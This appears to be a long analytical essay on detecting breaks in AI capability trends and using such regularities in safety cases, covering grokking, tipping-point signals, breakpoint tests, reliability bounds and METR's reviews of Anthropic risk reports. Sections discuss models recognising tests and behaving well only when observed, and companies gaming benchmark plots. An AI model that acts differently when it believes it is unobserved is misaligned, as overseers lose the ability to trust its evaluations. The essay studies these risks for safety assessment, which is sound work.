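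Two trends can also be incompatible. In dprkay's fits to Anthropic's index, the Opus models were improving by 34.8 points a year and the larger Mythos models by 27 to 29. If both trends continued, Opus would soon overtake Mythos, so dprkay expects either the Opus line to flatten or the Mythos line to steepen, though the conflict doesn't show which.

### Measures near their limits

When a score has a maximum, its growth has to slow down. Suppose a model starts with a 50% success rate and its log-odds of success rise by one in every period. Its success rate goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. A straight line fitted to the first three scores predicts 108% for the fourth. The linear trend must break, even though the model's ability is growing as steadily as before.

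The real maximum may be well below 100% if some questions are faulty. Epoch AI allowed for this in its index based on WeirdML by rescaling each score:

$$p' = \frac{p - g}{m - g}$$

Here $p$ is the raw score, $g$ is the score a model could get by guessing, and $m$ is the highest score possible. If $g$ is 10% and $m$ is 90%, a raw score of 85% becomes 94%, so a test that seems to leave plenty of room for improvement is nearly saturated.

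METR's time horizon has no maximum, but METR can run out of long tasks, and the estimates then become erratic instead of levelling off. In late 2025, when METR had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, *how to game the metr plot* noted that one or two more successes would raise a model's horizon considerably. Each success changes the success rate on those tasks by about 7 percentage points. The post also argued that a company could get ahead on this measure by training on machine-learning and cybersecurity problems similar to METR's.

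This is the most dependable warning sign because it follows from how the test works. But it only indicates that the trend in test scores may be about to break, so a forecaster who wants to know about the ability itself needs a harder test.

### Errors in one direction

Forecast errors should fall on both sides of a good trend line. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* lists four models (o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) that all reached their time horizons one to three months earlier than a seven-month doubling time implied. Those errors are only 0.14 to 0.43 doublings, and none would be remarkable alone. But if each model were equally likely to fall on either side of the line, independently of the others, all four would fall ahead of it only one time in 16.

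Assuming the errors are independent overstates the evidence. If the line started slightly too low, all four errors share that mistake, and people are more likely to plot models that set records. The warning still turned out to be right, as later doubling times were shorter, but it came late, because the faster progress had begun in 2024. Drifting errors usually mean that a small break has already happened, but they are useful if people notice them before much depends on the old line.

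### OpenAI's loss and the capability indexes

Another possible sign is that two measures stop moving together. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast, while the ECI and METR's own index showed no break.

METR's note of 5 December suggests that OpenAI's progress may have depended mostly on better use of output tokens before that month and more on pretraining since. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports, and they do not necessarily represent its views. Techkoll explains that both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so their scores reflect both token use and pretraining, while loss reflects only pretraining.

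A simple calculation shows what this explanation requires. Suppose that the two factors add up, that the index rose by 14 points a year both before and after February, and that pretraining contributed $x$ points a year before. If its contribution is proportional to the fall in loss, it is now $7x$. The contribution from better use of tokens was therefore $14 - x$ and is now

$$14 - 7x$$

Unless OpenAI's models have become worse at using tokens, this cannot be negative, so $x$ is at most 2 and pretraining supplied at most a seventh of the earlier progress. The limit is a quarter if loss is now falling four times as fast, and a tenth if it is falling ten times as fast.

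The earlier record fits this condition, since GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart with about the same loss. But with $x = 1$, the explanation also requires a coincidence, because progress from better use of tokens must have dropped from 13 points a year to 7 just as pretraining sped up. That could have happened if OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from token use to pretraining. METR or OpenAI could check by running old and new models on the same tests with a strict limit on output. If the explanation is right, those scores should have started rising faster in February, while scores without the limit did not.

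OpenAI measured the break in loss only on code, so the break could also be confined to code. Ivanov's results are some evidence against this. In his open models, losses on code, web pages and other text were strongly correlated, and his estimate hardly changed with the choice of text.

The divergence gave no advance warning of the break in loss, since both appeared at once. There had also been an earlier divergence in 2024, when the ECI sped up while OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat. After a divergence, a forecaster can no longer use one measure as a proxy for the other, so any forecast of capability from loss needs a new fit. Some divergences don't involve a break. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's because Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks and Epoch's depends more on difficult mathematics.

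### Signs inside a model

Researchers have also looked inside networks for signs of a coming change. Much of this work concerns grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022. They trained small networks on arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. A network soon gave the right answer to every sum in its training data but failed on new ones. Much later in training, its accuracy on new sums rose abruptly. The usual measurements don't show whether such a rise is coming. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) notes that a network with perfect accuracy on its training data and poor accuracy elsewhere might be about to generalise or might never do so.

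A progress measure is a quantity that changes smoothly while the visible behaviour stays the same. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the idea to work by Barak and colleagues in 2022. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found such measures for modular addition by working out the whole algorithm that a network had learned. It turns each number into an angle and adds two numbers by rotating around a circle, using identities such as

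$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

With $w = 2\pi k/p$ for a whole number $k$, adding $p$ brings the angle back to where it started, just as adding 12 hours does on a clock. Once Nanda and colleagues understood the algorithm, they could track it during training. The network first memorised the sums, then gradually built the algorithm while its accuracy on new sums was still poor, and finally removed the memorised answers. Its accuracy on new sums rose suddenly even though the network itself changed gradually.

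This is strong evidence that a sudden ability can have a gradual cause. But the method has a serious drawback as a warning sign, because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished algorithm to know what to measure, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about an ability that no model has yet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, says that progress measures typically come from analysing the mechanism at the end of training and then applying the result to earlier checkpoints. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) also relies on prior knowledge. It separates the part of a network's output that follows the correct rule from the rest, which is possible because the rule is a known checkerboard pattern on a 48 × 48 grid.

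Researchers have therefore looked for signals that can be measured without knowing the algorithm. *ILDR* (2026) reports that the overall size of a network's parameters, one of the most studied candidates, typically shifts only at the jump or after it. A more promising signal is the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move away from the path that training is following. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* reports that in experiments on modular arithmetic, this curvature grew 10 to 1,000 times larger, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalised. Blocking movement away from that path prevented grokking, but increasing the curvature did not make it happen sooner.

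In those experiments, the warning time grew as the 1.27 power of the time to grokking, over 43 runs. A run that took 10 times as long to grok would therefore give about 19 times as much warning. This regularity must break for long enough runs, because it would eventually put the warning before the start of training.

Many of the other signals have never been properly tested as forecasts. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) criticises one earlier set of indicators because its inventors reported no lead time, no false-alarm rate and no comparison with simpler methods. It presents forecasts for individual training runs, with a blind test whose rules were fixed beforehand. One of its own indicators looked good at first but failed when the researchers tried to confirm it, which is a good reason to distrust any indicator chosen because it would have worked in the past.

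These signals all concern when something will happen within one training run, but another method tries to predict what larger models will be able to do. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small language models, training them further on examples of a particular task. Models that had been no better than chance at the task could then do it to some extent, and with more examples the ability appeared in still weaker models. Snell and colleagues measured how the point at which the ability appeared shifted with the number of examples, and extrapolated back to estimate where it would appear without fine-tuning. On four tests where larger models were already known to succeed, the method could predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

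Fine-tuning has the advantage that a developer needs only examples of the ability and doesn't have to understand it. But a fourfold increase in scale is small, and the jump had already occurred on the tests used. The method also assumes that larger models will be trained in the same way, so it would not have predicted reasoning models.

### Critical slowing down

Ecologists have a warning sign that requires neither examples nor a known mechanism. Some lakes can stay clear for years as fertiliser washes in, then quickly turn murky. As such a system nears a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. This is called critical slowing down, and *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) lists uses of it for ecosystems, the climate and epileptic seizures.

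*Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) derives the effect for a simple system. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the distance from equilibrium at step $t$, and let a fraction $\lambda$ of it remain after each step, while random shocks of variance $\sigma^2$ keep arriving:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \lambda\,\varepsilon_t + \eta_t \qquad\qquad \text{Var}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\lambda^2}$$

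As the system approaches the tipping point, $\lambda$ rises towards 1. The variance is $1.3\,\sigma^2$ at $\lambda = 0.5$, $5.3\,\sigma^2$ at 0.9, and $50\,\sigma^2$ at 0.99. Successive measurements also become more similar, because the correlation between them equals $\lambda$. An ecologist can look for both changes without knowing what causes them.

The evidence from real lakes is mixed. In 2011 Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported adding predatory fish to a lake over three years and seeing warning signals more than a year before its food web finished changing. A later study of lake records, cited in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026), concluded that the signals have limited applicability. The theory itself implies that the signals can fail. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) explains that a system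 can also tip because of a large random shock, or because conditions change too fast for it to keep up. In both cases the slowing down may be weak or absent.

The sign would apply to AI training only if the system returned to an equilibrium after a disturbance and that equilibrium lost its stability gradually. Someone would also need many closely spaced measurements of a quantity that the loss of stability affects. An evaluation trend meets none of these conditions. Each release is a different model, and a company that adopts a new training method changes the system from outside, without the old models first becoming unstable. With only 13 models, the standard error of a correlation between successive scores is also about 0.25, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

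The long plateau before grokking is a better candidate for critical slowing down. A researcher could slightly perturb a network's parameters at different points in training and count the steps it takes to recover. If recovery slowed before the jump, but not in networks that never generalised, critical slowing down would be a useful warning sign within a training run, though it would not help predict the next change of method.

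### Testing for a break afterwards

Once some data from after a suspected break are available, the usual test is a piecewise fit, in which two straight lines meet at a breakpoint $t_0$:

$$y = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\; t - t_0)$$

The slope is $b$ before the breakpoint and $b + c$ after it. Since two lines always fit at least as well as one, a fair comparison needs a penalty for the extra parameters, $c$ and $t_0$. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which Epoch used to decide between one line and two:

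$$\text{BIC} = n \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + k \ln n$$

Here $n$ is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of squared errors, and $k$ is the number of fitted parameters. The curve with the lower BIC is preferred. With 13 models, two extra parameters add $2\ln 13 \approx 5.1$ to the BIC, so the break has to reduce the RSS by at least 33% to be worth including. With 100 data points, a 9% reduction would be enough.

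Searching for the breakpoint also raises the chance of a false alarm. An analyst who tests for a break at one date chosen in advance can set the false alarm rate at 5%. If she tests ten dates and reports the strongest result, the rate would be 40% if the tests were independent. The tests share data, so the true rate is lower, but it is still well above 5%. In 1993 the economist Donald Andrews worked out how to correct for the search. For a change in one coefficient, with a search over the middle 70% of the data, the estimated change has to be about 2.9 standard errors from zero, instead of the usual 2, to keep the rate at 5%.

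A break can look large and still be uncertain. Korenblit, a data science student, refitted METR's time horizons, allowing for errors in the human times. The best breakpoint was in early 2024, and the slope after it was almost eight times the slope before. But he called the result "a lean, not a clear win", since the curve with a break received only 64% of the weight when he weighted it and a straight line by how well they predict.

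### How long it takes to notice

Suppose that the time horizon has been doubling every 7 months and starts to double every 4. After $t$ months, the true value is ahead of the old trend by

$$\frac{t}{4} - \frac{t}{7} = \frac{3t}{28}\ \text{doublings}$$

Suppose also that individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings. The gap reaches two standard deviations, or 0.6 doublings, after 5.6 months. By then the horizon has grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.7-fold under the old trend.

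| New doubling time | Months until the gap is 0.6 doublings | Actual growth | Growth on the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25.2 | 18.4-fold | 12.1-fold |
| 5 months | 10.5 | 4.3-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 4 months | 5.6 | 2.6-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 3 months | 3.2 | 2.1-fold | 1.4-fold |

In every row the horizon is about 1.5 times what the forecaster expected, because the scatter alone determines how large the gap must be before she notices it. A small break takes much longer to find than a large one, but it adds no more error to her forecast in the meantime.

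She can do somewhat better by combining several models. With one release a month, the evidence for a faster trend passes two standard errors in the fifth month. But this assumes she knows exactly what the old trend was and when the break occurred. If she has to search for the date and applies Andrews's threshold as a rough guide, she needs six months.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but takes longer to detect a break. Suppose a forecaster tests each new model separately and raises the alarm if it is at least two standard deviations above the old trend. In a year with 12 releases and no break, she has a 24% chance of at least one false alarm. At three standard deviations the chance is under 2%, but she needs 8.4 months to notice a break, and by then the horizon has grown 4.3-fold.

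The assumed scatter may also be too small. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is a width of 3.6 doublings, or a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. If all of that error counted as scatter, the delay in detecting a change of slope would be about 17 months, but some of it affects all models alike and would not hide such a change.

### Breaks without a warning

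No analysis of past data can remove the limit that Goodman's riddle sets. A developer whose runs stop at $C = 1{,}000$ would get the same errors, variance and BIC whether or not the curve has a kink at $C = 2{,}000$. Any warning has to come from other information, such as a planned change to the training data or a measurement inside the network.

Ecologists have found the same limit in simulated populations, whose equations they know completely. *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals for network dynamics* (2025) cites a study of "silent catastrophes", in which such populations collapse without any of the usual warning signals.

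The more often warning signs precede breaks, the more their absence should reassure a forecaster. Suppose she puts the chance of a break in the next year at 30%, and warning signs appear in 10% of years without a break. Seeing no signs should lower her estimate to 19% if they precede half of all breaks, but only to 28% if they precede one break in five.

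## Using a regularity as a premise in a safety case

Even when a trend shows no warning signs, someone has to decide what may depend on it. If a safety case simply cites the trend as evidence that the next model will be harmless, readers cannot see which assumptions connect the two. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly criticizes the cyber case described earlier for giving evidence for the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, but no argument that links the evidence to the claim.

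An argument from a regularity needs at least five premises:

1. The regularity has held over a stated range of scales, dates and conditions.
2. The quantity it describes tracks the hazard.
3. The next system meets the conditions under which the regularity held.
4. The predicted value, plus an allowance for error, stays below the danger level.
5. If the regularity breaks anyway, the developer will notice in time to act.

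The conclusion is that the developer may rely on the prediction until the next test.

Barrett and colleagues calculate confidence in such arguments in two ways. The first multiplies the confidence in each component, which assumes that the components are independent. The second adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives a lower limit that holds even if the doubts are related. With 95% confidence in each of the five premises, the first method gives 77% and the second 75%.

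In these figures, noticing a break is one more condition that must be met, but it can also serve as a backup if another premise fails. Suppose the developer is 81% sure that the first four premises all hold, and that she would catch 80% of failures in time. The chance of a failure that she doesn't catch in time is then 19% × 20%, or about 4%. This works only if she can detect the failure without relying on the measure that failed. For example, a log of attempted break-ins might help if the time horizon has stopped tracking the hazard, but measuring the time horizon more often won't.

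### What could defeat each premise

The claim that "the time horizon doubles every seven months" is based on software tasks, models that METR could test, and the years 2019 to 2025. A forecast about hacking by an unreleased model in 2027 falls outside that record on all three counts. Another curve may also fit the record equally well and reach the danger level sooner. To rule that curve out, the developer needs successful forecasts made in advance, or some fact about training that favours the seven-month doubling.

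A regularity with a good record also can't support a safety case if its measure doesn't capture the hazard. A horizon set at a 50% success rate understates the danger if an attacker needs only one success. On the S-shaped curve used earlier, a model with a 20-hour horizon completes about 36% of 40-hour tasks. If three attempts at a task were independent, at least one would succeed 74% of the time. The real chance is lower, because a model often fails the same task repeatedly. The developer can test for the hazard directly on a small set of realistic tasks, and check that those results rose with the horizon in earlier models.

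Whether the next system meets the old conditions depends mostly on what the developer plans to change. A new training method, a new source of data or access to new tools would each be a reason to doubt that it does. The developer can list every change and train small models with and without each one. Feakins and colleagues would want this work in the safety case from the start. They object that in many AI safety cases, developers argue that a system is safe because nobody found a problem when it was ready for release. Aerospace engineers test engines, for example by firing birds at them, but they also base their argument for safety on decisions they made throughout the design.

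The allowance for error is often too small because it covers scatter around the fitted curve but not breaks in the trend. A developer can repeat the calculation with the fastest trend that the evidence supports. She can also make a weaker claim, which Barrett and colleagues point out may be held with more confidence. For example, she may not be able to defend the claim that "the horizon will stay under 40 hours." She could instead claim that "there is at most a 10% chance that it will exceed 40 hours," which includes the uncertainty and lets readers decide whether 10% is acceptable.

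A company can notice in time that a regularity has broken only if its safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports a lapse from May 2025 to April 2026. A company can test its response by planting a known fault, such as a model trained to misbehave in a specific way, and timing how long its staff take to find and stop it. Even a fast response comes too late if the first failure does irreversible harm.

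A developer probably cannot investigate all of these doubts at once. Barrett and colleagues would rank them by how far each would lower confidence, how likely it is to be correct, and how much work it would take to resolve. They also want people outside the company to look for defeaters, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. For most capability forecasts, a planned change in training probably belongs near the top, because it is quite likely to matter and the company already knows about it.

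### Uses of a forecast, ranked by the cost of an error

How much support these premises need depends on what the developer does with the forecast.

| Use | If the forecast is wrong | What it should have behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing the next test | The test comes too early or too late | A recent trend and an estimate of the fastest plausible pace |
| Setting a margin | The developer stops too soon, or has less room than she thought | Several trends that fit the data, with their errors |
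| Replacing a test | Nobody measures the model, so the error can last until something goes wrong | A record of advance forecasts for the same measure and a similar recipe |
| Supporting a claim that a model cannot do harm | People trust the claim and may remove other protections | All five premises, plus direct evidence about the hazard |

The ranking mostly depends on how soon someone would discover the error. A developer who uses a trend to choose the date of a test will learn from the test whether the trend was right, but she loses that check if she uses the trend instead of a test. A claim that a model cannot do harm can remove even more checks, because it may be the reason for leaving out monitoring, access controls or staff review.

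Missing a danger can also be far worse than taking an unneeded precaution. Suppose a precaution would prevent a harm, and the loss from the harm would be 100 times the loss from taking the precaution. A developer who wants to minimize expected loss should take the precaution once the probability of harm exceeds 1%. If a trend gives a 20% chance of passing the danger level, that forecast is far more than she needs to justify the precaution, but it is useless as evidence of safety.

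### A danger level of 40 hours

Suppose that a company considers a time horizon of 40 hours on hacking tasks dangerous. Its newest model has a horizon of 20 hours, and it tests for the hazard every six months. Between tests it trains new models and lets its staff use them. If the horizon is $h$ now and doubles every $d$ months, then after $\tau$ months it will be

$$h \times 2^{\tau/d}$$

If the doubling time is seven months, the horizon at the next test will be 36 hours, which is below the 40-hour limit. If it is 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, the horizon will be 63 hours. The company's models would then pass the limit after 3.6 months, and the company would use dangerous models for more than two months before the test.

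Even on the slower trend, the predicted horizon of 36 hours is only 0.14 doublings below 40 hours. If individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings, as in the earlier example, there is about a 32% chance that the model at the next test will exceed 40 hours. If the developer also gives the faster trend a 20% chance of being right, her confidence that the horizon will stay under 40 hours drops to about 55%.

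A margin has to cover both growth and error. Let $H$ be the danger level and $e$ the allowance for error, in doublings. The largest horizon at which the company can safely wait until the next test is

$$h_{\max} = H \times 2^{-(\tau/d\,+\,e)}$$

With $H = 40$ hours and $e = 0.6$, or two standard deviations, the limits are:

| Time between tests | Limit if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Limit if it doubles every 3.6 months |
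|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14.6 hours | 8.3 hours |
| 3 months | 19.6 hours | 14.8 hours |
| 1 month | 23.9 hours | 21.8 hours |

A company at 20 hours that tests every six months has already waited too long under either trend, while monthly tests would be enough under both. Monthly tests also make the choice of trend matter much less, because the two limits in the last row are only about two hours apart. A developer who cannot tell which curve is projectible can avoid much of the problem by extending it only a short way.

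The worst-case delay is the time between tests plus the time it takes to run a test, interpret it and act on the result. If those steps take two months, monthly tests can leave the company three months behind, and the second row of the table applies.

Frequent testing doesn't correct a measure that is consistently too high or too low. METR's horizons could be wrong by a factor of about 2.3 if its human times differ systematically from those of the relevant people. If the horizons are too low by that factor, the company's present model would have a true horizon of 46 hours and already be past the danger level. The company couldn't detect this error from the trend, so it would need better human times for real hacking tasks or a direct test of the hazard.

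### Records without a failure

Safety cases also rely on regularities in behaviour. For example, a developer may want to argue that a model will not delete a customer's files because it has never done so in testing. Suppose that each trial has the same probability $p$ of failure, independently of the others. The probability of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

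$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model completes 10,000 trials without a failure, the developer can use the statistical rule of three to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If customers then give the model 10 million tasks, that rate would still allow about 3,000 failures.

Showing through testing that a disaster is rare takes an enormous number of trials. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing alone could not establish the reliability that engineers required of some critical software. To show that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on a single machine. Trials of a language model can accumulate faster because a company can run many copies at once. A model that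 handles 10 million tasks a day would complete 3 billion in ten months. But somebody has to check whether each task ended in a failure, and they may mistake subtle sabotage for success.

The bound also requires the trials to be independent and future cases to come from the same source as past ones. Ten thousand variations on 20 prompts are closer to 20 independent trials than to 10,000. If a model behaved well in tests where it could only read files, those tests don't show how it will behave when it can delete them.

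### Conservative Bayesian methods

The rule of three does not use anything the developer knew before the trials. A Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge, but it usually needs a full prior distribution, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could defend beliefs that detailed. In software reliability, researchers including Littlewood, Strigini and Peter Bishop developed conservative Bayesian methods for this problem. The engineer states only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with them.

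Suppose that an engineer is confident to degree $\theta$, on the basis of the design and how the company built it, that the failure rate is no higher than a very small number $\varepsilon$. She wants to know how confident she can be, after $n$ clean trials, that the rate is no higher than a larger number $b$. In the worst case, all the probability $\theta$ lies at exactly $\varepsilon$, and all the rest lies just above $b$, where clean trials do the least to rule it out. Bayes's theorem then gives

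$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

Let $\varepsilon$ be 1 in 100,000, $b$ be 1 in 1,000, and $n$ be 3,000.

| Confidence in the design before testing | Lowest confidence after 3,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 99.4% |

The same test record supports very different conclusions depending on how well the engineer understood the system beforehand. This is one reason an explanation matters in a safety case even when the record is perfect. $\theta$ is hard to justify for a language model because nobody designs the model's behaviour piece by piece, as an engineer designs a control program.

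In 2020 Littlewood, Strigini, Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao studied how much a good record for an old system can support a replacement that is thought to be better. In a simple version of the argument, a developer is 99% sure that the old model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new model is no worse. She can then be at least 89% sure that the new model's rate is below 1 in 1,000. However long she tests the old model, this argument cannot get her above 90%, so any further confidence has to come from evidence about the new model.

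### When a model can recognise a test

Both calculations assume that a trial is a fair sample of later use. This is easy to accept for emeralds, since nobody seriously expects them to be green only when a gemologist has examined them. It is harder to accept for a language model, because the model may be able to detect a change in conditions and might then stop behaving well.

A machine can behave differently in a test than in normal use. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars met the nitrogen oxide limit in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times that limit on the road. The laboratory results were accurate, and further laboratory tests would not have exposed the problem. Researchers found it by measuring the exhaust of cars in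 normal driving.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but training could produce something similar in a model without anyone intending it. Developers can reward good behaviour only where they or their automatic graders can see it, so a model that behaves well only when it appears to be observed would earn the same reward as one that always behaves well. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes the related point that it's hard to tell from published results whether a company's training has simply taught its models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

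Models are also getting better at telling when they are being tested. METR's *Notes* summarise a study from November 2026 in which Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the alignment tests from the capability tests, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. Earlier in the year, METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 had concerned the effect of such awareness (METR, 2026). This evidence doesn't show that models behave worse when they believe a situation is real, but that possibility can no longer be dismissed simply on the grounds that models can't recognise a test.

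Clean tests cannot make up for this. Suppose that before testing, a developer assigns an 85% chance that a model fails once in 100,000 tasks, a 10% chance that it fails once in 1,000, and a 5% chance to the grue-like hypothesis that it behaves well in every test and badly in use. After 3,000 clean tests, the 10% falls to 0.6%, but the 5% rises to 5.7% because the grue-like hypothesis implies a clean record.

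Tests that the model cannot recognise would help. Suppose a model recognises 90% of 10,000 tests, and its behaviour in those is no evidence of its behaviour in use. The developer then has 1,000 informative trials, and the bound on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. If the model recognises 99.9% of the tests, only ten are informative and the bound is 26%. Developers should therefore report both how often a model passes tests and how often it can identify them. They can also draw tests from real use, monitor real use directly, or look for the mechanism inside the network.

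Conditions can also change in ways that don't involve a model detecting a test. A model might have behaved well only because it never had an opportunity to do serious harm, or wasn't capable enough to take one. Its good record would then depend on those limits, and more capable successors could behave worse.

### Low risk because of limited capability

The main outside judgement of Anthropic's models in 2026 relied mostly on the models' limited capabilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would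 detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusions.

A safety conclusion based on a model's limited capabilities relies on an inability argument, which stops holding once models become capable enough. METR (2025) relied partly on such an argument for Claude Opus 4. It thought the model could in theory be doing significant misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not reveal, but judged this unlikely because of experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. By November 2026, the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the word "limited" was being applied to much stronger systems. A safety case that relies on inability should state the capability level at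 which its argument fails, so that evaluation trends can be used to estimate roughly when the next review is due.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on experience with the company's earlier models to claim that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "unlikely" in the newer ones. If Anthropic had checked ten earlier models and found no problems, and the next model were a random draw from the same process, the exact rule of three would still allow a chance of a problem as high as 26%. The next model is not a random draw, and the earlier checks may have missed something.

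Anthropic combines this with three other lines of evidence: attempts to produce misalignment on purpose through adversarial training, a review of how it trained the models in question, and an alignment assessment of those models. It rates the problem "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each line of evidence and "very unlikely" overall. That inference can be sound. If the four lines were independent and each cut the odds by a factor of three, together they would cut them by a factor of 81. But experience with earlier models and the assessment of the new ones could both be misleading if models recognise when they are being tested. If those two lines count as only one, the factor is 27.

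The report lists this possibility among its limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities and behaviour change suddenly with scale. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's rating of the risk rose from very low in February to low in August. Because such a rating can change within six months, it should have a review date.

### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's reports on automated research show how hard it is to replace a test that models have saturated. In February 2026 the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had saturated most tests of autonomy. Even if those 16 were a random sample of the company and all had said that the model could not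 do the work, as many as 17% of the staff might have disagreed.

METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. It asked Anthropic for more leading indicators, which would change before the risk did.

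In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research that applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and said that it had not relied on observations of current models.

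This is a sensible use of an uncertain trend. If the policy counted only observed acceleration, the company might have to wait months for the data to show a change of slope. A threshold that also counts expected acceleration lets the company act earlier but causes some false alarms. The disagreement over whether AI caused the recent speed-up matters less here than for a long-term forecast, because the company needs only a reasonable chance that the acceleration will continue.

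The weakness of acting on an expectation is that outsiders cannot easily check it. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence in its assessment of Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. A company could have interpreted similar evidence as a reason to wait. Cotra argues that companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could verify or falsify, and that nobody can confidently put a limit on the risk of losing control of AI, even over a few months. A written rule would help. For instance, a company could commit to treating the threshold as met if any of three named forecasters gave at least a 20% chance of crossing it within six months.

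### Limits based on loss

Pachocki's proposed limits would make pretraining loss part of such a rule, and companies could pass each limit only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. A company can measure the loss of a finished base model without forecasting it, but it also needs to know what a model with that loss could do, and the regularities linking loss to abilities are the weakest. OpenAI expects transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, which is beyond the losses for which it has reported abilities.

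Kaplan mostly objects to the premise that the measure tracks the hazard. His main example, reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3. A limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also thinks a developer could very easily evade the limit by distorting the loss.

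He also worries that a limit on pretraining would encourage a shift to reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, the limit could lower one risk while raising another, and the loss curve would reflect only the reduction.

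Measuring compute instead would not solve the problem. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training. Many used far fewer. California's law on frontier AI uses that figure to decide which models it covers. As methods improve, a fixed limit on compute allows increasingly capable models. A fixed limit on loss at least accounts for better pretraining methods.

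Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add the problem of overhang in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Researchers would keep finding better methods while a limit was in force but would not use them in a large run, so progress could catch up very quickly if the limit ended or one company broke it. If a six-month limit held OpenAI's loss at 0.76 while research continued at the recent pace of 0.156 a year, the company might then train a model with a loss of about 0.68. That would take it in one step to the bottom of the range where OpenAI expects transformative capabilities. This estimate overstates the danger if some of the recent fall in loss came from larger training runs, because the limit might also delay spending on those.

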